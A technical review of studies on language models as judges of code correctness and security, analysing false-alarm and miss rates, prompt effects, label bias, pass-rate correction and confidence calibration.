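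Most other recent results on PrimeVul pairs are similarly low. *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) reports that earlier methods based on language models judged 8% to 11% of pairs correctly. The main exception is *TREAT* (2025), which reports 90.8% for GPT-4.1. A model that judges 90.8% of pairs correctly must also judge at least 90.8% of the functions in them correctly, yet the best accuracy in the same work's single-function test was 69.5%, by Claude Sonnet 4. The paired test may have been easier, for example because it showed both versions together, and until someone reproduces the figure it is not good evidence that the problem is solved. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite one other high result, 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs, from a system of cooperating model agents that writes out how the code is supposed to behave before judging it.

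## Judges that reject correct programs

In CWE-Trace, some models leaned towards reporting vulnerabilities and others towards reporting none. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on a more basic task, deciding whether a short program meets its written requirement, and found that they erred mostly by rejecting correct programs. GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs in a standard benchmark when prompted only for a yes or no, and 73% when also prompted for an explanation and a repair.

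### Five models under three prompts

Jin and Chen used more than 700 problems from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, three collections of small programming problems with tests. They paired a correct solution to each problem with a faulty one. The models saw the requirement and the code but could not run anything. The shortest prompt required only a verdict, and a longer one required a verdict followed by a brief explanation. The "full" prompt required a verdict and then, only if the answer was "no", an explanation and corrected code.

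Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate and then the miss rate, in per cent. Jin and Chen call false alarms "false negatives" and misses "false positives".

| Model | HumanEval, verdict only | HumanEval, with explanation | HumanEval, full | MBPP, verdict only | MBPP, with explanation | MBPP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 / 2 | 59 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 36 / 4 | 74 / 0 | 88 / about 0 |
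| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 34 / 5 | 35 / 10 | 35 / 11 | 40 / 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 / 2 | 34 / 1 | 36 / 1 | 59 / 7 | 56 / 7 | 62 / 5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57 / 17 | 87 / 7 | 84 / 6 | 75 / 4 | 92 / 0 | 88 / 2 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 36 / 7 | 31 / 15 | 49 / 5 | 61 / 5 | 48 / 7 | 74 / 4 |

Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the full prompt lowered the accuracy of all five models on both benchmarks, by 1 point (Gemini on MBPP) to 24 points (GPT-4o on MBPP). It also reduced misses. On MBPP, it removed nearly all of GPT-4o's 19 misses but raised its false alarms from 184 to 451, about 14 extra false alarms for each miss avoided. That ratio holds when half of the programs are faulty. If one program in ten were faulty, it would be more than 120 to 1.

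Misses were more common on QuixBugs, a small set of classic algorithms with known defects. Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs there under both shorter prompts. Llama's false alarms rose from 53% under the verdict-only prompt to 78% under the full prompt, and its misses rose from 28% to 30%.

Some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. Jin and Chen report a second set of full-prompt results as the baseline for a later experiment, and on HumanEval the two sets differ by up to 10 points. Claude's false-alarm rate is 36% in the first set and 46% in the second. Gemini's is 34% in the first and 25% in the second, and with the second figure it would show no increase over the verdict-only prompt. The large increases for GPT-4o and Llama appear in both sets.

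### Why asking for more produced more flags

Jin and Chen propose that asking a model to justify and repair makes it look for faults, so it needs less evidence to flag a program. The wording of the full prompt fits this explanation, since two of its three steps apply only to faulty code. A model could take a request for corrected code as a hint that the code is wrong. But that hint can't be the whole cause, because the middle prompt asked for an explanation whatever the verdict, and GPT-4o's false alarms still more than doubled. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that a richer prompt may imply a stricter standard of review, and that they tried only one wording of each prompt.

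The model gave its verdict before its explanation. Unless it reasoned privately before answering, the explanation cannot have influenced the verdict, so the request for an explanation must have changed the outcome by itself. The study is therefore evidence against asking for a justification after the verdict, but it provides little evidence about letting a model reason before it decides.

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations of 4,190 false alarms by their main complaint. The most common complaint, at 48%, was a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% of the explanations relied on an invented requirement, 13% on a supposed mistake at a boundary (such as "<" where "≤" was needed), and 12% on a misreading of the specification. Complaints about style or speed were rare. These categories describe what the models wrote after flagging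 the code, and "logic error" adds little to the verdict that the program is wrong.

The explanations sometimes contradicted the verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o compare the two, and it found 61 contradictions in its own judgements and 147 in Gemini's, out of roughly 2,900 each. Of GPT-4o's contradictions, 93% were rejections whose explanations described the code as fine. Gemini mostly did the reverse, passing code while describing a fault in it. A reviewer could catch only a small fraction of GPT-4o's false alarms by reading the explanations, since it produced over 500 under the full prompt alone.

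For faulty programs that the models rightly flagged, GPT-4o also compared the models' explanations with the known fault. The explanations described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but gave the right type of fault in only 38% to 75%. Both ranges should be read with caution, because "wrong output" is a safe guess for most faulty programs and the fault types overlap. In Jin and Chen's example of a mismatch, a function that counts digits has a loop that stops at the wrong number. The model identified the loop condition as the problem but called it missing logic, whereas the label was a misused value. A developer could have fixed the program from that explanation. The section "Correct verdicts with wrong explanations" covers security faults, where a correct verdict can rest on an entirely different fault.

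### Running the proposed repair

Jin and Chen also tested a remedy that uses the repair as evidence. Whenever a judge flags a program and supplies a corrected version, their filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. There are four outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the repair was unnecessary and the filter changes the verdict to a pass.
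- If the original passes and the repair fails, the filter also changes the verdict to a pass.
- If the original fails and the repair passes, the flag stands.
- If both fail, the filter falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in the prompt. If that settles nothing, the original verdict stands.

Averaged over the five models, false alarms fell from 55% to 16% on HumanEval, from 69% to 29% on MBPP and from 51% to 24% on QuixBugs. Misses rose by at most 2.5 points for any model. They can rise because a faulty program can pass a small set of tests.

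This result is limited because the filter uses the benchmark's own tests. A correct reference solution should pass them all, so a team with such tests could run them on the original program and would hardly need the judge. A trial with only the generated tests would show whether the filter helps when good tests are missing, which is when people want a judge.

### Faults that models write themselves

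The miss rates in Jin and Chen's study may also be too favourable, because the faulty programs contain single, known bugs, many of them planted. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, used faults from models' failed attempts to solve problems. Eight models wrote functions for CoderEval, a benchmark of Java and Python problems, and then judged one another's functions, their own, and the human-written reference solutions. The models were three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. The sample had 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, labelled by whether they passed the benchmark's tests.

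Crupi and colleagues first checked those tests. They dropped 59 of the 460 problems because the reference solution failed its own tests, and another 27 because an empty function, or one that returned only a fixed value, passed.

GPT-4-turbo was the best judge but still not a good one. On Java it passed 50% of the faulty functions and flagged 28% of the correct ones. On Python it passed fewer faulty functions (35%) but flagged more correct ones (54%). Its agreement with the tests beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement), was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It was better at rating written summaries of code, where it agreed moderately with human raters.

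Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that asked for a rationale and one that didn't, and kappa barely changed. This doesn't contradict Jin and Chen, because a judge can make fewer misses and more false alarms while its kappa stays about the same.

One of their experiments helps to explain the high miss rate. They planted a small bug in each of 332 correct functions that both GPT models had passed. Both models flagged at least 88% of the altered functions, although GPT-4-turbo missed half of the Java functions that models had got wrong on their own. Those failed attempts may be harder to spot because they can be coherent programs for a slightly different task, while a planted bug breaks a program that otherwise makes sense.

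Crupi and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4-turbo's verdicts were stable by rewriting the same 332 functions without changing their behaviour, for example by turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop or renaming a variable. GPT-4-turbo had passed every original, but it rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these verdicts might have changed even if the model had judged the original code again, because the sample contained only functions it had passed once.

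### Did the judges undervalue human code?

Crupi and colleagues also report that judges underestimate code written by people. Their score is the share of functions that the judge passes minus the share that pass the tests, so a negative score means the judge is too harsh. For GPT-4-turbo on Java, the score was −0.47 on human-written functions and between +0.19 and +0.41 on those written by the various models. All eight judges scored below zero on human code, averaging −0.37.

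The comparison is uneven, though, because the human-written functions were included only if they passed their tests. Their score therefore cannot be above zero, and −0.47 means that GPT-4-turbo flagged 47% of them. The model-written functions included many failures, so a judge that accepts faulty code can score above zero on them. For example, a judge that rejects 28% of correct functions and accepts 50% of faulty ones, regardless of who wrote them, would score −0.28 on a set where every function is correct and about +0.27 on a set where 30% are correct.

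This objection doesn't account for the whole gap. GPT-4-turbo flagged 47% of the human-written Java functions but 28% of all correct Java functions, so its false-alarm rate on correct model-written code must have been below 28%. Crupi and colleagues suggest that this is because human code is less natural to a language model. Difficulty may also be a reason, since the human solutions cover every problem, while the correct model-written ones presumably come mostly from the easier problems. Comparing only problems that both a person and a model solved would separate the two explanations.

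To find why the judges erred, the researchers read 15 misses and 15 false alarms from each one. They attributed 37% of the misses to wrong behaviour the judge failed to notice, 32% to missing context about the surrounding project and 27% to ambiguous requirements. The most common cause of false alarms, at 33%, was hallucination, in which the judge criticised statements that were not in the function or said a requirement was missing when the code met it. Misread statements came next, at 19%. Every judge contributed equally, so each small model counts as much as GPT-4-turbo in these percentages, and several of the small models hardly agreed with the tests.

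### Choosing the better of two programs

Many evaluations ask the judge which of two programs is correct instead of asking for a verdict on one. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges this way on 5,352 pairs built from programming-contest problems. Each pair had one good and one bad answer to a code generation, code repair or test-writing task. Judges could not declare a tie, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, averaging 82% over the three tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 80%. Models that write out long reasoning before answering did far better than most others, many of which scored below 60%.

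A high score here shows that a judge can rank two attempts at the same problem. This ability is useful for picking one of several candidate programs, but the score doesn't give a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. Suppose a judge gives the correct program a 0.3 probability of being correct and the incorrect one 0.2. It chooses correctly, but if it judged each program alone with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag both. A judge could therefore score 100% on pairs and still reject every correct program. The paired format also reveals that exactly one program is correct, which a reviewer with a single program doesn't know.

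Jiang and colleagues' data show how much accuracy judges lose when they can't compare programs. Ten models scored each program separately from 1 to 5, and for most of them about half of the pairs tied. Qwen3-32B scored the good program higher in 39% of the code-generation pairs, scored the bad one higher in 11%, and tied them in 49%. Tied programs get the same verdict at any pass mark, so these scores could give correct verdicts on both programs in at most 39% of pairs. Guessing each verdict by coin flip would get both right in 25%. When Qwen3-32B saw both programs together, it chose correctly 75% of the time.

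When models compared two programs, swapping the order changed their accuracy by up to 14% and affected Gemini 2.5 Pro least. Jiang and colleagues ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which stops a preference for one position from inflating the score.

### Labels that move the verdict

Irrelevant cues other than order can also influence a judge. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes to the prompts for CodeJudgeBench pairs without changing the code, always attaching the note to the program shown first. One note called the first program "refined" and the other the original draft. Others said that most developers preferred the first program's style, that a well-known model wrote it, or that it was more detailed. Zhao and colleagues compared accuracy when the first program was correct with accuracy when it was wrong.

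For Qwen3-4B on code generation, the results included:

| Note about the first program | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | Average accuracy | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% | 46% |
| "refined" | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% | 56% |
| longer and more detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% | 39% |

The last two columns follow from the published accuracies if both orders count equally. The "refined" label moved about a tenth of the choices to the labelled program but left average accuracy almost unchanged. An evaluation that reported only the average would miss this effect, just as accuracy alone did not show the leanings of the security judges in CWE-Trace. Swapping the order of the programs does not remove this bias in practice, because a label such as "refined" usually stays with its program.

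Zhao and colleagues also found shifts in a GPT judge. Its accuracy at choosing the correct test fell from 77% to 63% when it was given a note that one answer had rich formatting and entertaining trivia. However, a general-purpose Qwen configuration gave its answer in the required format on only about 44% of inputs, and some of the Qwen3-4B percentages cannot come from the full number of pairs. These percentages seem to leave out unanswered pairs, so part of a shift could come from the model answering different pairs under each note.

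The audit measured choices between programs, so it does not show how many extra false alarms a label would cause on a single program. Its results are still a reason to hide authorship, praise and earlier verdicts from any judge that doesn't need them.

### Estimating how much code is correct

Developers of coding models often use a judge to estimate what share of a model's programs is correct, and report the share that the judge passes. Overcorrection can make this estimate far too low. If 80% of a set of programs is correct and GPT-4o has the error rates it showed on HumanEval, it will pass 60% of the set under the verdict-only prompt and 21% under the full prompt.

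If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo the distortion. Let θ be the true share of correct programs, q1 the chance that the judge passes a correct program, and q0 the chance that it flags a faulty one. The false-alarm rate is then 1 − q1 and the miss rate is 1 − q0. The judge passes correct programs at rate q1 and faulty ones at rate 1 − q0, so the overall pass rate is

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0) = θ·(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0)

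and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

With p = 0.60, q1 = 0.70 and q0 = 0.90, the estimated share of correct programs is 0.50 / 0.60, or 83%. As a check, if 833 of 1,000 programs were correct and 167 were faulty, the judge would pass 583 of the correct ones and 17 of the faulty ones. That is 600 in total, which matches p.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The paper also shows that the raw pass rate is too high when θ is below (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1) and too low when θ is above it. In the example, this threshold is 25%, so the judge's pass rate is too low for any set in which more than a quarter of the programs are correct. The judge also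 shrinks differences between coding models, so if one model's programs are correct 10 percentage points more often than another's, their pass rates differ by only 6 points.

The correction fails when q0 + q1 = 1, because the denominator is zero. Such a judge flags correct and faulty programs equally often, so its pass rate contains no information about θ. When the sum is close to 1, the correction can be calculated, but it magnifies every error. With GPT-4-turbo's rates on Python from Crupi and colleagues (q1 = 0.46, q0 = 0.65), the denominator is 0.11, and a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 9-point error in the estimate.

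The error rates themselves have to come from programs with known answers, and uncertainty in them carries over. When many programs are judged, Lee and colleagues' approximate variance is

Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

where n is the number of programs judged, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of faulty and correct programs with known answers. Suppose the 60% pass rate came from 1,000 programs, and the error rates from 100 correct and 100 faulty ones. The estimate is then 83% plus or minus about 14 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from q1, so 150 correct and 50 faulty programs would narrow it to about 12 points. Lee and colleagues give a procedure for choosing such a split from a small pilot sample.

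It may be better to skip the judge and check programs directly. A random sample of 200 from the set in question would estimate the same 83% to within about 5 points. Lee and colleagues derive when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than direct checking with the same number of human labels. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must exceed about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are correct. None of the seven judges they assessed this way was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. The correction is therefore most useful when the judge is accurate, or when labelled programs already exist and checking new ones is expensive.

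Reusing old labels requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the new code. The share of correct programs may change, and Lee and colleagues show that their estimate then remains sound while several rival corrections become biased. But the error rates also change with the prompt and the kind of code. Correcting GPT-4o's 21% pass rate under the full prompt with error rates measured under the verdict-only prompt gives 27%, which looks plausible even though the true share is 80%. Applying GPT-4-turbo's error rates on Java to Python programs, half of which are correct, gives −43%, which is clearly wrong because a share can't be negative.

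## How confidence compares with tested code security and correctness

A confidence score helps a reviewer only if it tracks how the code behaves when run. Three studies compared confidence scores with test results for code written by language models. In these studies, confidence means the probability that the code is correct or secure, not the probability that a verdict about the code is right.

### Early measurements on generated code

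Spiess and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, all now several generations old. The models filled in missing lines in 1,988 functions from real Python projects, wrote short functions from descriptions (the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks), and repaired single-line bugs. Code counted as correct if it passed its tests, except for 3,000 repairs that had no tests and had to match the known fix exactly.

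The raw confidences predicted correctness poorly. The best skill score for any combination of model, task and signal was about 0.05, and most were negative, meaning the confidences did worse than a constant answer. When GPT-3.5 stated its confidence in a completed line as a number, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.42. Only a third of those lines passed their tests.

Token probabilities predicted whether a line matched the original much better than whether it worked. After recalibration, the product of GPT-3.5's token probabilities had a skill score of 0.38 for an exact match but only 0.07 for passing the tests. About half of the lines that passed differed from the original.

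### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Both methods use past cases to recalibrate a raw confidence. Platt scaling has four steps:

1. Collect outputs with known test results, separate from those to be scored later.
2. Convert each raw confidence p into a score s, for example the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. Find the two numbers w and b that make the observed results most probable under the curve below.
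4. Put each new score through the same curve.

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·s + b))

Suppose a model gave 100 outputs a confidence of 0.9, and 60 of them were correct. It gave another 100 a confidence of 0.6, and 40 of those were correct. Fitting Platt scaling to these results gives w ≈ 0.45 and b ≈ −0.59. The fitted curve changes a confidence of 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.4. For a new output, it would change a confidence of 0.8 to 0.51. As long as w is positive, the order of the outputs stays the same, so Platt scaling cannot improve discrimination.

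Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of correct outputs does not fall as confidence rises. It sorts past outputs by confidence and, wherever a higher level has a lower share correct than the level below it, merges the two and gives them their pooled share. It repeats this until the share correct never falls from one level to the next. For example, suppose four equally large groups of outputs with confidence 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 were correct 20%, 50%, 40% and 70% of the time. The two middle groups merge at 45%, so new outputs at 0.6 or 0.7 both get a calibrated confidence of 0.45.

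Isotonic regression can fit any rising shape, but with little data each step may depend on a handful of cases. Its ECE is zero by construction on the data used to fit it, so it must be tested on fresh data. Spiess and colleagues chose Platt scaling because some of their datasets had only a few hundred examples. They fitted the curve on four fifths of the data, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been used for testing.

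The results for GPT-3.5 included:

| Source of confidence | Lines: skill before → after | Lines: AUROC | HumanEval: skill before → after | HumanEval: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 → 0.07 | 0.67 | −1.70 → 0.15 | 0.77 |
| Average token probability | −0.87 → 0.08 | 0.68 | −0.18 → −0.02 | 0.61 |
| Probability of "True" against "False" | −0.15 → 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.14 | 0.74 |
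| Stated number | −0.92 → 0.00 | 0.53 | −0.24 → −0.05 | 0.54 |

Across all models and tasks, Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03. Much of that improvement came from scaling signals that could not distinguish correct from incorrect code to a constant value, which Spiess and colleagues call "bucket collapse". After scaling, the confidence that models stated as a number had a skill score of at most 0.02 for every model and task.

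Scaling also needs labelled data from a similar task, and it could take more than 64 labelled cases to give positive skill. A curve fitted on one function-writing benchmark worked almost as well on the other, with average skill falling only from 0.14 to 0.12. Applying a curve fitted on line completion to function writing lowered skill from 0.12 to −1.28. GPT-3.5 succeeded on 33% of the lines but on 65% to 72% of the functions, so the curve fitted on lines gave far too low a probability of success for functions.

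Showing the model its earlier test results worked better for line completion. Before asking GPT-3.5 about a line, Spiess and colleagues gave it five earlier completions and told it which had passed. When these examples were similar to the new case, the skill score was 0.08 before scaling and 0.15 after. With random examples, it was −0.29 before scaling and 0 after. Like scaling, this method requires completions that have already been tested.

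### Stated confidence in 36,000 programs

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, studied calibration for code security rather than correctness. They used SALLM, a set of 100 Python tasks designed to elicit 45 types of security weakness. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each wrote 20 programs per task at each of six temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its next token, for a total of 12,000 programs per model.

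Each program went through functional tests and then an exploit test, which attempts a known attack. The study counts a program as secure only if it passes all the functional tests and the attack fails. The model then estimated, in a separate request, how likely its code was to be secure. "False Trust" is the number of insecure programs to which the model gave a confidence of at least 0.8, divided by the total number of programs.

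Each cell below gives the ECE, the Brier score and the False Trust rate. The first row averages over all six temperatures, and the other rows use temperature 0.

| Source of confidence | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.46 / 0.38 / 33.9% | 0.25 / 0.26 / 17.5% | 0.41 / 0.37 / 38.3% |
| Stated number after listing possible vulnerabilities | 0.55 / 0.49 / 42.3% | 0.70 / 0.65 / 57.8% | 0.43 / 0.39 / 31.8% |
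| Token probabilities | 0.81 / 0.78 / 85.0% | 0.81 / 0.80 / 83.5% | not available |
| Share of the 20 programs that passed the tests | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.1% | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.0% | 0.00 / 0.01 / 0.1% |

By the study's definition, only 14.0% of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 16.8% of Gemini's and 6.2% of Qwen's were secure. Using each model's percentage as the confidence for all its programs would have given Brier scores of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.06, far better than the scores for the models' stated confidence. Token probabilities scored worse than stated confidence. GPT-4o-mini's were at least 0.8 for nearly every insecure program, so they could not be used to flag insecure code.

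The False Trust rate understates the danger of relying on high confidence, because it divides by all programs instead of only the confident ones. If 33.9% of all GPT-4o-mini's programs were insecure with confidence above 0.8, and only 14.0% of all its programs were secure, then at least 33.9 / (33.9 + 14.0), or 71%, of its confident programs were insecure. Siddiq and colleagues therefore cannot be right that its code is insecure about 33% of the time when its confidence is above 0.8. The same calculation gives at least 51% for Gemini and 86% for Qwen.

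Temperature hardly affected the plain stated number but greatly changed the second row. GPT-4o-mini's ECE fell from 0.55 at temperature 0 to 0.09 at 0.8, which Siddiq and colleagues count as an improvement in calibration. But at temperature 1.0 the Brier score was 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 that a constant answer would score. The model's confidence had fallen to about the average success rate but did not distinguish secure programs from insecure ones.

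### Why the sampling method scores almost zero

For the last row of the table, the study tested all 20 programs for each task and used the share that were secure as the confidence for every one of them. It then compared this confidence with the same 20 test results, so the row contains no prediction, even though its result looks near-perfect.

Suppose 3 of the 20 programs are secure. Each program gets a confidence of 0.15, and 15% of them are secure, so the gap is zero. The same holds for any number of secure programs. All the programs for a task share one confidence, so they fall into the same bin, and no choice of bins can create a gap. The ECE would be zero for any model.

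The Brier score is low for a related reason. If a share p of a task's programs are secure, the task contributes p(1 − p) to the score, which is zero when all 20 pass or all 20 fail. At temperature 0 the 20 programs are nearly identical, so they usually all pass or all fail.

Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that this confidence cannot distinguish between programs for the same task. A more serious problem is that calculating it requires the exploit test results, which already show which programs failed. Testing ten programs and predicting the results of the other ten would at least be a forecast, but it would measure how repeatable the results are rather than the model's ability to assess its own code. Agreement among a judge's repeated verdicts, however, can be calculated without test results.

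### What the prompt asked and what the label required

The main finding, that models are overconfident about security, depends partly on a mismatch between the prompt and the label. The prompt told the model to assume that the code passes its functional tests and asked how likely it was to be secure, but the label is positive only if the code both works and resists the attack. If a program contains no vulnerability but crashes on a missing import, the model should give a high probability that it is secure, and the study would record that answer as False Trust.

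A small fault is enough for a program to be labelled insecure, however well it resists attack. In one of the study's later repair trials, GPT-4o-mini's code failed mainly because its output lacked a final newline.

The size of the effect can be estimated. Let F be the share of programs that work and S the share of working programs that are secure. Suppose also that the broken programs would be secure equally often if someone fixed them. A model that answered the question accurately would then have an average confidence of S, while the label would be positive for a share F·S. The apparent overconfidence is

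S − F·S = S(1 − F)

| Model | Work | Work and are secure | Secure among working | Gap from the mismatch | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 14.0% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 16.8% | 31% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.0% | 6.2% | 44% | 0.38 | 0.40 |

By this estimate, the mismatch accounts for more than half of the gap for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, and for nearly all of it for Qwen. Qwen's working programs were secure more often than those of the other two models, although Siddiq and colleagues describe it as the worst of the three at security. Its low score comes mostly from code that did not work.

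Siddiq and colleagues present "execution gating" as a remedy, but it also provides a direct check. When they kept only the programs that passed the functional tests, the ECE fell from 0.464 to 0.294 for GPT-4o-mini, from 0.252 to 0.153 for Gemini and from 0.413 to 0.286 for Qwen. They used the same confidences as before, so the ECE fell because the label now matched the question, not because the models had become better at assessing their code.

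An ECE of 0.15 to 0.29 on working code is still large. ECE doesn't show whether a model was overconfident or underconfident, and the study doesn't report the signed gap between confidence and actual security for working code alone. GPT-4o-mini was probably overconfident, since its confidence averaged 0.60 over all programs and only 39% of its working programs were secure. Qwen's confidence averaged 0.47 over all programs and 44% of its working programs were secure, so its errors may have gone in both directions.

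### Two sets of security figures

A further difficulty is that the study reports two different results for what it describes as the same measurement, stated security confidence on the SALLM tasks. The figures above come from its comparison of ways to obtain confidence. Its comparison of security with functional correctness gives lower ones:

| Model | ECE, first set | ECE, second set | False Trust, first set | False Trust, second set |
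|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.463 | 0.411 | 33.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.254 | 0.161 | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.414 | 0.241 | 38.3% | 9.0% |

Siddiq and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is too large to be sampling noise, because their 95% intervals for the first set exclude all the values in the second. The share of secure programs is the same in both sets, so the confidences must differ. The two sets of confidences may come from two rounds of questioning or from differently worded prompts.

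The choice affects which models look overconfident. In the second set, Gemini's average confidence was about 0.24, and 31% of its working programs were secure. Qwen's average confidence was about 0.26, and 44% of its working programs were secure. Both models therefore look underconfident about the question they were asked. Only GPT-4o-mini looks overconfident in both sets. In the second, its average confidence was 0.54, and 39% of its working programs were secure.

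Overconfidence about functional correctness is much better established, because the prompt and the label concern the same property. GPT-4o-mini's average confidence that its code worked was about 0.92, but 35.6% of it did. The corresponding figures were about 0.97 and 54% for Gemini, and about 0.91 and 14% for Qwen. All three models gave at least 0.8 confidence to nearly every program that failed.

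Siddiq and colleagues conclude from this that models judge the security of their code more reliably than its correctness. They suggest that vulnerabilities are visible in the text, while functional failures depend on missing libraries, configuration and other conditions outside it. But their security label also requires the functional tests to pass, so it depends on the same conditions. The models gave lower confidence for security than for correctness, and when few programs succeed, lower confidence produces a smaller ECE whether or not it is higher for the programs that succeed.

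### The rise at repository level

Siddiq and colleagues also used 125 tasks from AICGSecEval, which is based on real projects in C, Java, PHP and Python. The model received a description of a known vulnerability and up to 50,000 tokens of the project's code, and had to write a patch. The study then built the project, ran its tests and tried the exploit. All three measures became much worse than on SALLM, for which the study uses the second set of figures:

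| Model | ECE | Brier score | False Trust | Secure | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.411 → 0.697 | 0.32 → 0.62 | 16.9% → 83.2% | 14.0% → 16.4% | 0.54 → 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.161 → 0.721 | 0.19 → 0.63 | 9.6% → 70.1% | 16.8% → 11.4% | 0.24 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.241 → 0.734 | 0.19 → 0.66 | 9.0% → 73.9% | 6.2% → 7.3% | 0.26 → 0.79 |

The last column adds the reported overconfidence gap to the share of secure code. The gap rose because the models became far more confident while the share of secure code hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini gave a confidence of at least 0.8 to almost every insecure patch, so a rule that sent patches below 0.8 to review would have stopped almost none of them.

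Siddiq and colleagues attribute the rise to the complexity of real projects, but the difference in tasks may matter as much. On SALLM the models wrote new code from a prompt designed to lead them into a vulnerability, whereas here they had just written a fix for a vulnerability that the prompt described. Being told to remove a flaw plausibly makes a model more likely to report that the flaw is gone. An experiment that used the same kind of task in small and large projects could separate the two explanations.

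Many of the patches also failed to build, and these were all counted as insecure. Among patches that did build, the ECE was 0.499 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.524 for Gemini and 0.517 for Qwen. GPT-4o-mini's was only 0.036 higher than in the first set of SALLM figures, which the study uses as the baseline for this calculation. Siddiq and colleagues attribute 82% of GPT-4o-mini's total rise in ECE, 58% of Gemini's and 45% of Qwen's to failed builds. These percentages are rough, because they are based on overall repository ECEs of 0.661, 0.891 and 0.601, while the study elsewhere reports 0.697, 0.721 and 0.734.

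### Using calibrated confidence to trigger repairs

Siddiq and colleagues then fitted calibrators on half of the SALLM tasks and tested them on the other half, 6,000 programs per model. They used isotonic regression for functional confidence. For security, they used a logistic regression whose 17 inputs were the model's confidence and counts of 16 risky code patterns, such as calls to "eval", which executes text as code. This second calibrator is partly a small vulnerability detector, so its performance does not depend on the model's confidence alone.

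Whenever the calibrated security confidence was below 0.5, the model received its program back with an instruction to fix any vulnerabilities, up to three times. This did more harm than good:

| Model | Working code | Working and secure code | Flagged programs made secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% → 12.4% | 6.9% → 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.0% → 54.7% | 15.5% → 15.5% | 0% |
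| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 15.4% → 6.6% | 5.8% → 2.4% | 2.4% |

None of the models repaired a flaw that required replacing a dangerous function, such as Python's "pickle", which can run an attacker's code while loading data. They usually kept the call and added superficial checks around it. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose, from 0.216 to 0.740 for Qwen.

Siddiq and colleagues have more confidence in the filter than their results support. They blame the repair step and say that the filter correctly identified risky programs. But GPT-4o-mini had 189 fewer secure programs after the repairs, and the procedure changed only flagged programs, so the filter must have flagged at least 189 secure ones. A threshold of 0.5 makes such mistakes likely. When only 7% of programs are secure, a calibrated confidence can reach 0.5 for at most 14% of all programs, so the rule flags nearly everything. A better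 rule would weigh the chance of fixing a flaw against the chance of breaking a good program. With repairs this poor, it would rarely request one.

Explicit permission to replace the dangerous function helped GPT-4o-mini and Gemini remove 35% and 42% of such vulnerabilities. But at most 4.6% of the resulting programs both worked and were secure. Removal rates that ignore whether the code works overstate success, since an attack can also fail because the program no longer runs.

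### Confidence in code revisions

When a model revises existing code, it copies most of the text, and only a few tokens involve a real choice. Averaging all the token probabilities can therefore hide an uncertain choice. If 99 of 100 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the crucial one has 0.3, the average is 0.983, barely below the 0.99 it would be if every token had a probability of 0.99. The lowest token probability shows the uncertainty more clearly, because it falls from 0.99 to 0.3.

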